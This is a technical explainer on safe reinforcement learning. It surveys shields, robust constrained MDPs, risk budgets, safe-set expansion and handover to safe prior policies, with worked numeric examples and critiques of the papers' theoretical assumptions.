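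*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also avoids adjusting penalty weights. Its algorithm calculates the worst-case cost and the worst-case objective separately. If the policy exceeds a budget, the next update reduces that cost; otherwise, it improves the objective. The algorithm provably finds a policy that stays within every budget and is at most ε worse than the best such policy, after a number of updates that grows as 1/ε². The previous method needed about 1/ε⁴ updates and could still exceed the budget by ε. The stronger result requires knowing how far below the budget the best policy stays.

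One test combines rare rewards with a separate safety cost. A swimmer moves between six islands and earns a reward only at either end of the river, while the danger from whirlpools increases towards one end. The new algorithm found a policy within the safety budget, but the previous method did not. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new algorithm also took 49 seconds, compared with 191 for the previous method. The test is much easier than finding a door in a large building, because the swimmer can start on any island.

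The proof also requires a density-ratio bound that becomes very strict for long tasks. With discount factor γ, every transition in the uncertainty set must be less than 1/γ times as likely as it was in training. At γ = 0.99, a 10% chance of a pit may rise only to about 10.1%, and a zero chance must stay zero. Ganguly and colleagues didn't enforce this bound in their experiments, and the algorithm still performed well. They leave a proof without the bound to future research. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) is a more recent paper on the same problem of controlling reward and safety together.

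## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield applies a worst-case calculation while the agent is running. It checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and blocks those that are too risky according to the model. The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it also holds during the long period of random movement that sparse rewards can cause.

### Safety rules and permitted actions

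Designers usually write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). The rule G ¬pit means that the robot is never in a pit.

A shield can enforce a rule if every violation can be confirmed after a finite number of steps. "The robot delivers each parcel within 30 steps" is such a rule. "The robot eventually reaches the door" isn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later.

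Rules about deadlines depend on the past, so the shield tracks past events with a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a rule for the video game Seaquest under which a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. The automaton for this rule needs 31 states to count the steps. In the shield's model, each combination of an environment state and an automaton state is a single state, so the rule becomes a list of states to avoid.

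The classical shield ignores probabilities and treats every possible outcome as a move that an opponent might make. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review by Könighofer and colleagues, describes the calculation:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
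4. In the unmarked states, permit only actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Suppose a ramp slopes down to a pit, and a robot on the ramp may slide in whatever it does. The calculation marks both the ramp and the pit, so the shield stops the robot before it drives onto the ramp. Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, so a robot that starts in an unmarked state never breaks the rule, provided the model includes every outcome that can happen.

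The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the delivery address. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states. Realistic environments may still be too large.

The classical shield can be very restrictive because it blocks any action with even a tiny risk. The review demonstrates a less strict version with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course 5% of the time. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. A zero-risk shield sent it on a long detour, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps kept the drone slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

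A shield can keep the robot off the more rewarding but dangerous 30-step route beside the pit. But someone has to set the risk limit, and the shield prevents only the harms specified in its rule.

### Why a shield can speed up learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested shields in six grid worlds with sparse rewards, where the agent couldn't observe the complete state. Their shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. It permits an action only if at least one plan would still be safe from every state on the updated list.

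The researchers trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. The table gives averages over the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode. For the agents in the last two rows, they began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
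| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shielded agents also learned faster, mainly because their episodes lasted long enough to reach the goal. In a world with obstacles, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. If a robot has a 5% chance of falling at each random step, it has only a 9% chance of lasting 47 steps, so it rarely gets far enough to find the reward.

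The shield also blocks dead ends, which are harmless areas from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. For example, a robot may have to choose between a dead end, a dangerous hall and a safe corridor to the door. Choosing at random, it enters the corridor in a third of episodes, but with the shield it does so every time. In another test, an unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, where it avoided the moving robots but never reached the goal. It averaged a reward of −100, when 991 was possible.

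A shield doesn't show the agent where the reward is. In a world called Evade, a shield blocked few actions, raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal only from about 1% to 8%, and hardly improved learning. A shield also wouldn't help an agent much in finding a sequence of twenty exact moves through a building without pits or dead ends.

The results after removing the shield suggest that an agent can come to depend on it. An agent that has never experienced the consequences of an action, because the shield blocked it, has little reason to avoid that action later. Gradual removal exposed the agents to a few penalties first, but it gave up the safety guarantee.

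The guarantee requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that, for a rule that only forbids harm, this list may include transitions that never happen but must not omit any that do, since a missing transition could lead into a pit. Their rule against dead ends requires the exact list, because an imaginary transition could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

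### Small risks that add up

Many shields with a risk limit above zero judge each step separately, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions in a building, each with a safe route and a shortcut with a 3% risk of a fall, and the limit for the whole trip is 10%. At each junction, the shield permits the shortcut because the robot could take safe routes from then on. But a robot that takes all ten shortcuts has a 26% chance of falling.

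To keep the probability of unsafe behavior within a set limit, a shield has to take earlier risks into account. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield, even one with a complete record of the past, can make every policy safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged.

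Their proof uses an environment with five states, which could represent a lift that takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. On each floor, one route is safe and the other always ends in a pit. The robot's chance of falling into a pit must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad route on only one floor meets this limit, but a policy that takes it on both floors always falls. When the robot arrives on floor 1, the record doesn't show what it would have done on floor 2. The shield therefore has to block the bad route on at least one floor, which interferes with the policy that takes the bad route only on that floor, even though that policy meets the limit.

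Heck and colleagues propose shields that start strict and gradually permit more of the choices that agents have suggested. Before each addition, the algorithm checks that the worst permitted policy would still meet the safety limit. Additions must wait until an episode ends. For example, if each floor of a building has a route where a robot could fall, a shield that changed during an episode could permit that route on whichever floor the robot reached, and the robot would fall every time.

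### Passing a risk budget from state to state

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by making the agent divide its permitted risk among the possible outcomes in advance. In the lift example, the agent could assign a risk budget of 100% to floor 1 and 0% to floor 2, or 50% to each. Both choices are within the limit because both average 50%.

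Their shield also works when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. It takes four steps:

1. A simulator samples the outcomes of every action in every state of the safety model.
2. A statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the counts into a range for each transition probability. Together, these ranges define a robust MDP.
3. A worst-case calculation gives a number β(s) for each state, which is an upper bound on the chance of breaking the rule if the agent acts as safely as possible from there.
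4. The agent starts with a budget equal to the overall limit p. At each step, it proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget v(s′) for each possible next state, which must be at least β(s′).

If the current budget is y, the shield accepts a proposal when

Σ ρ(a, v) × max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

Here ρ(a, v) is the probability that the agent chooses action a together with the budgets v, and U(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that fit the ranges. The condition means the expected next budget can't exceed the current one, even in the worst case. A state that breaks the rule has β = 1 and always requires a budget of 1. If the agent reached such states with a probability above p, its expected budget would exceed p, which the condition rules out.

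Suppose the robot can cross a pit by a bridge or go around it on a path. From the samples, the risk of a fall is between 0.01 and 0.05 on the bridge and at most 0.01 on the path. The robot's budget is 0.03, and it faces no further danger on the other side. If it takes the bridge with probability q, the condition is

0.05q + 0.01(1 − q) ≤ 0.03

so q can be at most 0.5. The robot may take the bridge no more than half the time. If more data narrow the bridge's range to between 0.02 and 0.03, the condition becomes 0.03q + 0.01(1 − q) ≤ 0.03, and the robot may always take the bridge. The bridge itself hasn't changed, and the lower end of its range has even risen, but the worst case is now less severe.

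Uncertainty about probabilities also limits how the agent can divide its budget. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.03, the next corridor is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the robot wants to save its whole budget for the dry case. It could assign 0.06 to the dry case and nothing to the wet one, because 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. If it knows only that the chance of a dry corridor is between 0.4 and 0.6, it can assign at most 0.05 to the dry case, because 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

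### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem guarantees that every policy that follows the shield breaks the rule with probability at most p, and that the agent always has a permitted choice. It requires a finite safety model, a starting value of β no higher than p, and true transition probabilities that lie within the estimated ranges. The last condition holds with a confidence level that the designer chooses, so the guarantee does too.

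The optimality theorem guarantees that for every policy that is safe throughout the robust MDP, some policy that follows the shield earns almost as much reward. If β is calculated exactly, no reward is lost. Otherwise, for returns between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2d/(d + m), where d is the largest error in β and m is the amount by which β's starting value is below p. With d = 0.001 and m = 0.02, the bound is about 0.1.

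This theorem requires bounded rewards, a starting value of β strictly below p, and a safety model in which each sequence of states and actions corresponds to only one detailed sequence in the real environment. If the safety model leaves out the colour of the parcel, and a policy takes risks only when it carries a red one, the shield may be unable to verify that the policy is safe.

The bound is much looser for the real environment when the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities. Suppose the worst error in any set of these probabilities is 0.001, the outcome is settled after 100 steps on average, and the safest policy beats the limit by 0.02. The safety guarantee still holds, but the permitted loss is about 1.7, which exceeds the highest possible return of 1, so the theorem gives no useful assurance about reward.

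### Where point estimates fail

The simplest alternative is to use the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of falling each time it crosses the bridge. In 20 test crossings, it has a 36% chance of never falling. If it never falls, the estimated risk would be zero, and the shield would always permit the bridge, even with a budget of 0.03.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observed this problem in experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs and a Pacman game. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields based on point estimates frequently earned high rewards but often broke the safety limit with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the limit wherever the researchers could construct them. With the smallest samples, they sometimes could not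 construct one, as in the slippery version of Pacman, because the worst case exceeded the limit whatever the agent did.

With more samples, the robust shields allowed more useful actions, and rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes. Fifteen episodes without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 18%, so the evidence for a stricter limit comes mainly from the proof.

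### The cost of learning the risks

Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, can be used to roughly estimate how much data a shield needs. Under this bound, estimating one risk to within 0.01 with 99% confidence requires ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 samples. The Clopper–Pearson method needs about a tenth as many when the true risk is around 2.5%. With that method, narrowing the bridge's risk range to between 0.02 and 0.03 would take about 8,000 crossings.

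A simulator can start each crossing at the bridge. A robot that has to find its own way there, and arrives in one episode out of 1,000, needs about 8 million episodes to make 8,000 crossings. If the risk of falling is 2.5% per crossing, it also falls about 200 times. Sparse rewards can increase the number of episodes needed, because an agent that hasn't found the goal may rarely reach the later parts of the route.

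Outcomes that never appear in the samples may still be possible. With 50,000 transitions to estimate and a 5% total chance of error allowed, each range is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. At that level, 20,000 samples without a fall still leave a possible risk of about 0.07% per step, or up to about 7% over 100 steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples can rule out unseen transitions, but the conclusion is wrong if a real hazard is rarer than the minimum.

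### Learning to shield in an unknown environment

Goodall and Belardinelli describe RECREG, a way for the agent to learn the shield while it works. RECREG trains one policy for the task and a backup policy to avoid harm. At each step, it estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If this risk is above the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead.

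The risk limits for the individual steps must add up to no more than the overall limit. With an overall limit of 5% and 100 steps, an equal division gives 0.05% per step. For episodes without a fixed end, the limits can shrink over time, with the tenth step allowed a hundredth of the risk of the first. Both divisions may block useful actions. The researchers also tried carrying unused risk forward to later steps, which is less restrictive.

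Their theorem is meant to guarantee that the violation probability stays within the overall limit if the backup policy alone would meet that limit from the start, but the conditions as printed are not quite sufficient. Suppose the limit is 5%, divided into 2.5% for each of two steps. The robot first has to cross a bridge with a 4% risk, so the backup policy takes over. It then reaches a junction with a safe route and a shortcut with a 2.4% risk, and the shield permits the shortcut because its risk is below 2.5%. The total risk is 4% + 0.96 × 2.4%, or about 6.3%. The designer can correct this by subtracting the backup policy's starting risk from the limit before dividing the rest among the steps.

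RECREG has three modes. In the first, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies from the first episode. In the model-based mode, the agent estimates these probabilities, and the guarantee applies only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. In the model-free mode, the agent estimates the risks directly, and the guarantee applies to the policy that learning eventually converges to.

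The number of trials in the model-based mode grows as (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent and ε′ is the permitted error in the risk. For H = 100 and ε′ = 0.0005, the squared term alone is 40 billion. The agent must also try actions that lead into pits before the shield is reliable.

In small simulated environments, RECREG worked much better than one would expect from these numbers. It met the safety requirement in almost every case, and most exceptions were in the larger environments. The researchers also compared RECREG's known-probability mode to ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a risk budget among possible next states.

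| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

Each method missed the requirement once, by an amount within the reported measurement error. RECREG earned more reward in every task, even though ProbShield has the stronger optimality theorem. That theorem shows a good policy exists within the shield, but the agent still has to find it, and choosing budgets as well as actions makes the search harder.

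### Changes within a known family

A shield can adapt more quickly if the designer knows what kind of change to expect. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) study robots whose friction, mass or gravity differs from one episode to the next. The robot can't measure these quantities directly, but it can infer their effects from how it moves.

Before deployment, a set of neural networks learns typical patterns of movement from 1,000 episodes. During use, the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of these patterns and recalculates the weights from recent steps. If the robot starts to slide further than usual, the shield adjusts the weights without retraining the networks.

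Conformal prediction converts recent errors into a margin Γ. The shield allows an action if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the required distance by more than 2Γ, one Γ for error in the robot's position and one for error in the obstacle's. With a required distance of 30 cm and a Γ of 10 cm, the predicted distance has to be more than 50 cm. If none of the sampled actions passes, the shield picks the one with the largest predicted distance.

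The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + e(1 − δ), where δ is the permitted error of the predictions and e is the share of steps without a safe action. With the 2% error used in the experiments, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists and 6.9% if none exists at 5% of steps. A 2% bound still allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, so it is a much weaker guarantee than a 2% limit on the chance of any violation.

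The proof also assumes that the hidden quantities stay fixed during an episode and that the robot's state includes the position of nearby obstacles. Kwon and colleagues argue that fixed quantities make the errors within an episode exchangeable, but successive errors can still be related. The shield collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode before it applies a margin based on conformal prediction, and a robot could fall during those steps.

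The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Training varied the physical quantities between 0.25 and 1.75 times their normal values, while the tests used 0.1 to 0.25 and 1.75 to 2.5 times those values and added obstacles. The shield, combined with a training objective that discouraged unsafe actions, usually kept violations low without losing much reward. Competing methods generally balanced safety and reward less well, even though they had access to the true hidden quantities. The tests went beyond the training range but involved the same kinds of changes.

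### An object missing from the model

None of these shields would reliably stop a robot from driving onto cardboard over a pit if the shield's safety model contained only positions and headings. The model would represent a square as the same state whether it had cardboard or solid floor, so the shield would permit the same actions in both cases.

| Shield | What the proof requires | What goes wrong with the cardboard |
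|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | The model includes every possible transition | The model has no transition from this square into the pit |
| Robust shield | The true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges | The samples came from solid floor, so the range allows only a small risk, but a fall is now almost certain |
| RECREG | The estimated risks are accurate for the current environment | Earlier visits made the square appear safe |
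| Adaptive shield | The state shows the nearby obstacles, and the prediction errors stay within the margin | The sensors don't report the cardboard as an obstacle, and recent steps predict normal movement |

The confidence level accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample, so it doesn't cover this failure, which comes from a floor that has changed since the sampling. RECREG could learn from a fall, but by then the robot may be damaged.

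The agent in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* can find a new route when an obstacle moves, without additional training. But to guarantee that the agent will never hit anything, the designer still has to supply a safety model with all the possible transitions and a correct list of safe states for each time step.

A designer can add a state for "unrecognised object ahead" and forbid the robot from driving into the object. This rule covers cardboard without naming it, as long as the camera reports the cardboard as unrecognised.

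## Exploring for a rare reward from a known safe start

A shield needs a list of possible transitions, or a simulator that can sample them, before the agent starts to explore. Without either, the agent has to learn about dangers while it searches for the reward, which takes a long time when the reward is sparse.

Suppose the robot's building is a chain of 20 junctions. At each junction the robot goes left or right, only one direction leads on, and the only reward comes after the last correct choice. A robot that chooses at random chooses correctly at all 20 with probability 1/2^20, or about once in a million episodes. It needs about 3.1 million episodes for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

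The harm depends on where the wrong choices lead. If they lead to empty corridors, the robot wastes about a million episodes. If they lead to pits, it falls about a million times, and half of those falls happen at the first junction. Until the first success, the reward is zero in both cases, so the robot cannot learn from it to avoid the pits.

### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching an unfamiliar state, works very well in the chain. Suppose the robot remembers where every choice led, always returns to the last junction it knows, and tries something new there. It makes at most one mistake per junction, so it finds the reward after at most 20 failures, and ten on average. If the wrong choices lead to pits, this also causes about 100,000 times fewer falls than random movement.

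But the robot's chance of reaching the door without a fall is still one in 2^20, because its memory only helps after a fall. If the first fall destroys the robot, the bonus doesn't improve its chance of reaching the door.

A bonus can also make an agent fall into the same pit many times. Suppose the bonus for the nth visit to a state is 1/√n, and the robot has visited every part of a corridor about 10,000 times, so each further step there earns 0.01. With ten steps left in the episode, staying in the corridor earns 0.1. Falling into the pit earns more than 0.1 until the robot has fallen about 100 times.

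Burda, Edwards and colleagues described similar behaviour in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their agent received a bonus when one neural network failed to predict another network's output for the current screen, which happens mostly on unfamiliar screens. It did very well in Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which DQN never scored. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggested that dangerous states stay novel because the agent rarely reaches them. These observations came from watching the agent play, so they don't show how much the bonus raised the death rate.

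### Expanding a known safe set

Much of the theory behind exploration bonuses assumes that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel dropped this assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They allowed the agent to explore only in ways that preserve, with a chosen probability, its ability to return. They proved that optimising over all policies that meet this requirement is NP-hard, and proposed an efficient algorithm that considers only some of these policies, so it is safe but may explore less than it could.

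Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) added a way to learn which states are safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead but not how safe each place is. It can measure safety, with some error, in the places it visits. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Start from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe.
2. Measure safety in some of these states and calculate a range for the true value.
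3. Use an assumption about smoothness to extend the ranges to neighbouring states, and mark a neighbour as safe only if the worst value in its range is acceptable.
4. Keep only the marked states that the agent can reach, and return from, without leaving the marked area.
5. Travel to a state in the enlarged set where a measurement would be informative, and measure again.

Suppose the robot tips over on slopes steeper than 20°, its sensor is accurate to within 1°, and the slope never changes by more than 4° per metre. A point d metres ahead is certainly safe if the measured slope plus 1° plus 4° × d is at most 20°.

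| Robot's position | Measured slope | Distance ahead that is certainly safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 8° | 2.75 m |
| 2 m | 12° | 1.75 m |
| 3.5 m | 16° | 0.75 m |
| 4.25 m | 19° | 0 m |

The return requirement matters when the robot can drive down a step but can't climb it. The floor below may be level, but if steep slopes surround it, the robot will be stuck there. The algorithm leaves that floor out until it has found a safe route back.

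SafeMDP calculates its ranges with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity at every point, with a margin of error. The margin grows with distance from past measurements, at a rate set by the length-scale. With one common formula, an exact measurement reduces the margin to 47% of its original value half a length-scale away and to 80% one length-scale away, and has almost no effect three length-scales away.

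If the length-scale is too long, the estimated uncertainty will be too low in places the robot has not measured. For example, if the designer sets it to two metres, a measurement at the edge of a pothole 30 cm wide reduces the uncertainty about the middle to less than 8% of its original value.

Smoothness also depends on what the robot measures. The distance to the nearest visible pit can't change by more than one metre when the robot moves one metre, so it is always smooth. But floor strength isn't smooth, because it can drop suddenly where cardboard covers a hole.

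*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) extended safe expansion to agents that don't know where their actions lead. Its method uses a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics and gradually enlarges the region in which a controller is provably stable. In simulation, the method learned to control a pendulum without ever letting it fall over. The theory assumes that someone resets the system by hand at every time step, which would be impractical for a robot in a building.

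### When the goal lies beyond the certified area

In the slope example, the robot stops at 4.25 metres. If the steepest point ahead is 19.5°, the robot could cross it, but with a possible error of 1° it has to allow for 20.5°. Taking more readings can solve this if their errors are independent. Sixteen readings would reduce the error to about 0.25°, and the robot could move forward again.

If the steepest point is 22°, more data won't make it safe. The door may be just beyond it, but a robot that obeys the rule will never earn a reward. SafeMDP's guarantee still holds because it only covers full exploration of the area the robot can safely reach. Regret has the same limitation when measured against the best policy within the safety limit. If no such policy reaches the door, a robot that never gets there has zero regret.

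Sometimes a safe way to the goal exists, but the agent can't find it by small steps. Suppose the robot can clear a ditch at 3 metres per second but falls in at any speed below 2. Staying on this side is safe, and so is crossing at full speed, but every policy in between is dangerous. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its set of certified policies grows to include the safe policies that can be reached from those known to be safe at the start by a continuous path through safe policies, but no such path leads across the ditch.

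*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that cautious exploration may even prevent an agent from discovering a safer route, since an action can look risky only because the agent has little data on it. The paper therefore aims for few violations during training instead of none. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, keeps the safety requirement and directs the agent towards informative states it may not be able to reach yet. The agent still learns about the dynamics on the way, which may later let it go further.

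### Handing over to a safe policy

A designer may find it easier to supply a safe policy than a map of safe states. A slow controller that keeps well away from every obstacle might be safe throughout a building, even if it reaches the door late or never. The agent can then explore for as long as this policy could still take over safely.

The alternative is to penalise accidents and let the agent learn to avoid them, but this often fails on difficult tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares its method, which intervenes before a fall, with two algorithms that treat falls as a constraint. One of them, CPO, had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode on a task with a four-legged robot called Go1, but ended training at 0.96. It also fell more often than ordinary PPO, which had no safety constraint, and earned a tenth as much reward.

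Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER that decides when to hand over. The designer supplies a safe policy, called the prior policy, a cost function that defines harm, and a budget d for the expected cost of an episode. At step t, the agent may take its proposed action a in state s only if

c + γ^t × Q(s, a) < d

- c is the discounted cost that the agent has already incurred in this episode.
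- Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior policy.
- γ is the discount factor.

If the action fails this test, the prior policy takes over. The published algorithm repeats the test at every step, which would let the agent regain control. The safety proof requires the prior policy to keep control until the episode ends, so an implementation should follow the proof.

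The algorithm computes the estimate Q from a learned model of the dynamics. At each predicted step, it adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.05 and the robot considers a shortcut near the start of an episode. The model predicts a cost of 0.02 and the uncertainty penalty adds 0.06. The total of 0.08 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. After more episodes nearby, the penalty may fall to 0.01. The total is then 0.03, so the robot may try the shortcut.

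The agent does its riskier practice inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can do better by itself. The agent also receives a novelty bonus for states where the model is uncertain. In the real building, the handover test stops it from following that bonus into a pit, as long as the cautious cost estimate is correct.

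### What the proof of SOOPER assumes

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode, including those during learning. It has four numbered assumptions:

1. **Gaussian noise.** The next state equals a fixed function of the current state and action plus random noise, which follows a bell curve and is independent at each step.
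2. **Smoothness.** The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, and the designer knows the maximum rate of change of each.
3. **Limited complexity.** The dynamics belong to a family of functions that a Gaussian process can learn, with a known limit on how complicated they are.
4. **A safe prior policy.** The prior policy stays within the budget under every model that the designer initially considers possible. In the real environment, its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

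The theorem also requires the learned model's error ranges to contain the true dynamics.

The building with pits doesn't strictly meet the second assumption. The robot's height and cost change suddenly at the edge of a pit, and the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the door. A designer could make the reward rise gradually over the last ten centimetres before the door, but can't smooth the edge of a real pit.

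The discount can make the budget much weaker than it looks. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 200 counts as 0.99^200, or about 0.13. A budget of 0.05 would therefore allow the robot to fall at that step in up to 37% of episodes. Sparse rewards make this worse because the goal is often far from the start, and the hazards near it count least. To limit the probability of a fall, a designer can use a discount factor very close to 1 or set a smaller budget.

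The uncertainty penalty needed for the proof can also be very large. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step, a state described by four numbers, noise of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, the theorem's formula multiplies the uncertainty by about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add almost 6 to the estimated cost, far above a budget of 0.05. Until its model was nearly perfect, the agent would hand over to the prior policy almost immediately, so it would remain safe but learn only from what that policy does.

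A second theorem shows that, ignoring constants, the total regret in reward after N episodes is at most Γ^3.5 × √N, where Γ measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics. Average regret shrinks if Γ grows slowly, and Wendl and colleagues present this as an improvement on earlier methods that could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring. But if reaching the door is worth 1, total regret can't exceed N anyway, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below N. With Γ = 10, that takes about ten million episodes, and a robot that had never reached the door until then would still satisfy the bound.

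The theory also treats the reward function as known, so the agent can plan a route to the door once it has learned the dynamics. In the practical version, the agent must also learn the reward function. If the prior policy never reaches the door, the agent has no example of a reward to learn from, and only the novelty bonus drives further exploration.

### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those in which the prior policy had trained. It was the only method tested that stayed within the safety limit throughout learning in every task. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. It also remained safe when controlling a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, and when its prior policy came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

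They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Its prior policy came from a simulator. In five separate training runs, the car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while its measured cost stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator, although five runs on one course can't establish a low accident rate elsewhere.

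The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which may agree and still be wrong. The simulations measured average cost over batches of 128 episodes. Even a batch without accidents would show only that the accident rate is below about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The experiments measured improvement over a working prior policy, so they don't show how long the agent would need to find the reward if its prior policy had never found it. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets between episodes and limiting the probability of reaching particular states as open problems.

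### Staying within reach of a safe region

A limit on average cost is unsuitable when the aim is to avoid any accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

The method starts with a simple backup controller and a region where that controller keeps the system once it is inside. For a pole on a cart, the region might contain all positions close enough to upright for the controller to keep the pole balanced. The learned policy may leave this region if it can still get back. Before each step, a shield uses a Gaussian process to predict what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then used the backup controller for up to N steps. The shield allows the action if the probability of returning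 to the region without passing through an unsafe state is at least 1 − ε_t. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

As in RECREG, which the same researchers developed for finite models, the risks ε_t permitted at each step must sum to no more than the overall limit. But this method doesn't have to reserve part of that risk for the backup controller, because the proof assumes that the controller never fails inside its region. Strictly, that assumption requires a limit on both sensor errors and disturbances. The paper models sensor errors with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size, and a large enough error could make the controller steer out of the region.

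The guarantee also holds only once the Gaussian process is accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli write that this calibration is often quick. In their simulated control tasks, they report no safety violations and higher rewards than with the other safe-learning methods they tested.

The return requirement limits how far the robot can search for a reward. If the backup controller has to return the robot to its safe region within 20 steps, and the robot moves one metre per step, it can never go more than about 20 metres away. It could not reach a door 50 metres away, even by a safe route. A larger step limit N extends the range but takes more calculation, and prediction errors accumulate over more steps. A wheeled robot can stand still in most places, so its designer might define many safe regions along the route, though each would need its own proof.

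### Approving a policy trained in a simulator

An agent can also do all its trial and error in a simulator, where falls are harmless, and enter the real building with a finished policy. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains such policies in many randomly varied simulators and adds a penalty where the simulators' predictions differ. Its theory assumes that the worst-case Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real dynamics is bounded. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that earlier work guaranteed safe transfer only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same, and it tries to relax that condition.

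*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) pairs each controller with a region of starting conditions in which statistical tests support its safety. In a simulated drone task, this region was 224 times as large as the one control-theory methods could certify. The paper also found that its controllers needed a larger region to work on a real drone and a real pole on a cart. Controllers like these could serve as the safe start for further learning.

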